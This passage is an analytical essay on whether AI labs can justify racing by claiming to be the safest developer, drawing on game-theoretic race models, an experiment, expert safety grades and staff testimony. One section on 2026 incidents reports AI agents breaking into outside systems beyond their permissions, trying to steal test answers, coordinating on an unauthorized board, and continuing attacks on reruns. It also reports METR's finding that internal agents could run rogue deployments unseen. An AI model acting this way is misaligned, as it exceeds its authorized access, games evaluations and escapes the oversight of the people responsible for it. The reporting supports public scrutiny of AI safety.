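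Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning is much like the safest-developer argument without the claim to be safer. A firm can go from "others will build it anyway" to "we should build it too" without being any more careful than its rivals.

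Other results from the model favor a careful lab. If a firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. A government project designed to put safety first could also make private firms more cautious. But a commercial lab may struggle to make such a commitment credible, especially if it has kept the option of continuing development when less careful rivals do, as Anthropic has since February 2026.

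*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab's restraint could achieve. The model covers the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Labs choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Gan sets the model up so that three racing labs each use 50%, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The best common rule for the labs, counting only their own interests, would cut that share to 0.06%, stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%.

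If only one lab cut its share to 0.06%, its rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. The risk is 53% with only two racing labs and 81% with four. As in the earlier example, a third lab that holds back is much better than a third lab that races, but slightly worse than no third lab. The four-point difference between holding back and staying out is too small to rely on, partly because Gan gives each lab a smaller share of the total hazard as labs are added.

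In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down when the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and by speeding up when the prize is comparatively small.

The effect of the number of competitors also varies between models. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the Chicago paper, which Polborn co-wrote a year later. It assumes that all the competitors end up with a product and that the least restrained one determines the risk of catastrophe. If the competitors value winning much less than they fear catastrophe, two competitors are the worst case, because in a larger field a little extra recklessness is less likely to change who wins.

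But this does little to reassure a careful lab. In Polborn's equilibrium, every player adopts the same restrictions, and the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of restriction are possible. A player with tighter restrictions than its rivals reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens them. A careful newcomer might still reduce the danger, but only by increasing the number of players.

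Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also slow deployment, because firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. First-mover advantages can instead make firms deploy AI too early.

### How people behave in a small race

These models assume that competitors calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online, paired them up and told each to act as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and always paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won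 100 units, worth £2, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 units available per round.

Winners then risked a setback that would cost them all their earnings from the race. The risk for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that each person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

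The strongest other pattern was that players responded to their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

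If labs behave like these players, a careful lab could encourage its rivals to be careful, but a careless rival could make the careful lab less so. The experiment cannot show which is more likely. Its players also risked only their own earnings, not a disaster that would harm everyone, and they had not chosen to join because they thought they were safer. Such self-selection could matter a great deal, as it did among the volunteers in Camerer and Lovallo's market-entry experiment.

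### From model teams to real labs

The labs could fairly object that much of what they hope to achieve is missing from these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can reduce the risk only by winning safely or by changing its rivals' calculations. The team cannot publish a safety method that others adopt, or help write a law that binds every team. Gan holds every lab's safety effort fixed in the main model, so the restrained lab has no safety discoveries to share.

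This influence could make a large difference. In the example with µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, all three teams would choose complete safety again if the third team's arrival lowered enmity from 0.5 to 1/3. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust and sharing technology, and reducing the number of teams through mergers. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it would have a similar effect if OpenAI kept it. But the models cannot show whether a real lab's influence is strong enough to offset the pressure the lab adds.

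In most of these models, each team also chooses its safety or speed only once, whereas real labs watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. In the kind of equilibrium they mainly study, firms race when the danger is low and pace when it is high, meaning that firms with equal capabilities wait for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, the same two firms might race or pace depending on what they expect of each other. If firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, pacing is harder to sustain because one can build a lead before the other responds. Openness therefore helps in this model, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model ignorance was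 always safest.

Nobody has measured enmity, µ or the size of the mistake d for any AI company, and the models' results are sensitive to assumptions like these. When Gan starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

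## Can every lab be right that it is the safest?

The race models take each team's level of care as given. In practice, a lab has to judge whether it is more careful than a rival, and the rival can also judge itself more careful. The symmetry objection is that every competitor can use the safest-developer argument, so a lab's belief in that argument is weak evidence for it.

Jim Nielsen makes the objection as a joke in *How AI Labs Proliferate*. In his version, some people decide that they can't trust any of the 14 competing AI labs with superintelligence and must build it themselves, and soon there are 15 labs. Nielsen adds that "we're the responsible ones" is each lab's founding myth as the labs spin out of each other. This fits the history fairly well, since Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all have founders who came from OpenAI.

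A lab's claim to be the safest can be weak evidence that it is. Suppose one of five labs is the safest and an outsider has no idea which, so each has a 20% chance. Suppose also that the safest lab is 95% likely to call itself the safest, and each of the others is 80% likely to do the same. When the outsider hears a lab make the claim, the probability that it is the safest rises only to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.64), or 23%. The claim would be much stronger evidence if careless labs seldom made it.

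### Three things a lab could mean

Only one lab can be the safest. If five labs are each 70% sure that they are, their probabilities add up to 3.5, but the total should be no more than 1 because at most one of them can be right. Each lab may have reasoned sensibly from what it knew about its own precautions. But the labs can read each other's claims, and a lab that finds its rivals equally confident should become less sure, unless it has evidence that they lack. One of the five may still be the safest, but the total doesn't show which. All five could be right if each meant something different by "safe", but then their claims would not help anyone choose between them.

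Most labs can be safer than average if one or two are very careless, just as most drivers can have fewer accidents than average. But being safer than average is a poor reason for a lab to build advanced AI, because the company that would take its place if it stopped may be very different from the average one.

The safest-developer argument requires only that a lab be safer than the rival that would replace it. If the next most careful lab would replace any lab that left, every lab except the least careful could be right, and even that one could be right if a worse company were waiting to enter. This version therefore avoids the symmetry objection, but it would justify nearly every lab in racing. Each lab compares itself with one rival and assumes that all the others will carry on, so the comparisons leave out the danger of having so many labs in the race. Most race models treat that danger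 as a large part of the risk.

Even a fairly careful lab can be wrong to claim that less careful developers would take its place. If the second most careful lab closed, its customers and staff might move to the most careful one. A lab therefore needs to know who would replace it. Altman named Google in 2015, but Anthropic's constitution refers only to less careful developers in general.

### Whether Amodei thinks only Anthropic should build AI

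Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Amodei of making an even stronger claim. Huang told journalists in June 2025 that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). The next month, Amodei denied that he thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry, calling the claim "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

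The record supports Amodei. In his reported remarks, Huang cites no statement in which Amodei says only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei has called for a national transparency standard covering all AI developers, and his idea of a Race to the Top makes sense only if other companies also build AI. Huang also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because Anthropic supports export controls on the kind of chips Nvidia sells.

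But in the same interview Amodei did compare Anthropic with its rivals. He said he co-founded it partly because other companies seemed insincere about their missions, and that safety work fails unless a company's leaders are "people whose motivations are sincere". He was in effect claiming to be more trustworthy than particular rivals. The better-than-average effect also tends to be strong for traits like sincerity and carefulness.

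### Motivated reasoning, marketing and what nobody has measured

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks the labs' reasoning is self-serving. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that each American company believes it must build self-improving AI first and claims that only it will deploy the technology morally. He says he made a similar mistake when he played down his colleagues' warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He told himself that the worst risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time.

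The same suspicion applies to Bengio's current work. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says he has never been more confident that AI can remain under human control. LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one source of bias, but Bengio still has reason to want to believe in it.

Employees can reason in the same way as companies. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that many safety researchers feel trapped because they expect "less conscientious people" to take their place if they stop, but may contribute to enormous harm if they continue. Benton, who left to join METR, doesn't doubt that many of them want to do right, but thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Tegmark likewise told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and called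 Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. If Benton and Tegmark are right, differences in character between the labs may matter less than the labs' founders suppose.

Staff might overrate their own lab's safety even if none of them were vain. Researchers with several offers will often join the lab that seems safest. Some will overestimate a lab's safety by chance, and they are especially likely to join it. People who come to doubt the lab are more likely to leave. Each lab could therefore end up with staff who sincerely think it is the safest, although this is an inference about how people choose jobs rather than a finding.

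No published survey appears to ask lab staff to rate their own lab's safety against that of its rivals, so the case that labs suffer from illusory superiority is an inference from studies of drivers, students and academic researchers. The closest evidence is from interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the nonprofit Palisade Research published in September 2026. According to Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, Palisade asked them directly about human extinction, but 12 people are too few to show how common a belief is. Herbst also offers the opinion, which is not based on measurement, that each lab's chief executive "thinks he's the safe pair of hands".

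Labs may claim to be the safest without believing it, since a reputation for safety can attract recruits, customers and political allies. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes the narrative that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the people building it can keep humanity safe. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the companies actually fear competition, and that talk of danger could win them relief from competing with each other and protection from China.

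Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders had these fears before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence destroying humanity in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he warned of an arms race in which companies would let safety slide, and hoped to get them to cooperate. Alexander also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, as evidence that people outside the companies are worried too. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

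This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it does not show that the people who feel it run safer companies. Claiming to be safer than a rival is also more useful for marketing than claiming that AI is dangerous, and Alexander's evidence is mostly about the danger.

### How outside experts rate the labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies without relying on their opinions of themselves. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, including testing for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling future AI. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and from a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts graded against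 absolute standards, so in principle every company could have earned an A.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

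These grades would give some support to a claim by Anthropic to be the safest. It led in five of the six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. But its overall lead over OpenAI was only 0.38 points, and both companies had a C+ in the previous edition. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed on the order.

Only four of the nine companies score above the mean of 1.27, so most could not accurately claim to be safer than average.

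The claim to be safer than a replacement rival depends heavily on who the rival is. The score would fall by 0.38 points if OpenAI took Anthropic's place and by 2.01 if xAI did. If Anthropic took OpenAI's place, the score would rise, so premise 2 would be false for OpenAI. These are differences in grades for safety practices, and nobody knows how they translate into differences in catastrophic risk.

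The index has other weaknesses, most of which the institute acknowledges. It relies mainly on what companies disclose, so it cannot easily distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. The institute assumes that official reports are true, and the index may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as a company's safety culture. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Still, favoritism probably does not explain Anthropic's first place, because Tegmark, the institute's founder, has sharply criticized the company.

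### The agent incidents of 2026

The index's evidence ends just before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that they were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company directly over six days, not the one or two mentioned in earlier accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized.

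Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic found that the models had acted alone, had not tried to hide what they did and had pursued only the task they were given. In October, according to Herbst, it reported further cases that it called less severe.

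OpenAI's incident was plainly larger, and its agents worked together, so the comparison favors Anthropic. But Benton thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe. Anthropic's experiments give this some support. In one of the four incidents, the model stopped its attack once it realized its target was real. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points, it usually kept attacking.

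The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and missed one of the four incidents, then widened the search to about 481 million. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so a lack of reported incidents is not good evidence that a company's agents behave well.

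Anthropic's disclosures also allow a rare comparison between a lab's first judgment of itself and a more careful one. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also said it should not have made such strong claims earlier, and attributed them partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. The first judgment had erred in Anthropic's favor, though one case does not establish a pattern. Anthropic published the correction itself and gave METR wide access to investigate. METR has also investigated OpenAI's incident, so openness to outside investigation does not clearly distinguish the two labs.

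### Being safer than a rival and being safe enough

The most careful lab may still not be careful enough. If its AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's had a 20% chance, the lab would be right to call itself much safer, but most people would presumably not accept either risk.

Senior staff at Anthropic and OpenAI admit that their labs have not made advanced AI safe. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed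 for much longer.

No company scored above a D+ for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's table, although the accompanying text gives the highest grade as C−. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without humans knowing.

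These admissions suggest that the labs' experts see some of their own failings. But people can be realistic about how badly their whole field is doing and still overrate their position within it, and only their position matters for premise 2.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He said openly that he thought AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in a catastrophe. He joined because he thought the company probably did more good than harm. A frontier lab can study the strongest models, demonstrate their dangers and support regulation, and he considered Anthropic unusually likely to do so. He felt worse imagining the field without Anthropic, though he noted that its staff would then be doing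 something else, perhaps something useful. He accepted that his colleagues and his financial stake in the company could bias him.

Carlsmith's case is more careful than the labs' usual statements, but it still depends on a personal judgment about a world that nobody can observe. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests a test that relies less on such judgments, which is to consider what rules would be good for anyone in a similar situation to adopt. The rule "race if you think you are the most careful" does badly on this test because almost every lab could follow it. Carlsmith answered a similar argument by saying that some competitors would race whatever the others did, so Anthropic could not stop them by stopping itself.

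He is probably right about those competitors, but a lab could instead follow the rule "stop if the others verifiably stop". According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. By July, none had committed to moving first, and their proposals did not define what would trigger or end a pause. Anthropic went slightly further in November with a six-week delay.

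*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a company which feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. Altman and Amodei have moved in this direction, and Bengio reports that both spoke to the UN Security Council about the need to slow down. But Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, points out that OpenAI has also tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company might have good objections to a particular bill, but audits would let a lab that really was safer than its rivals prove it.
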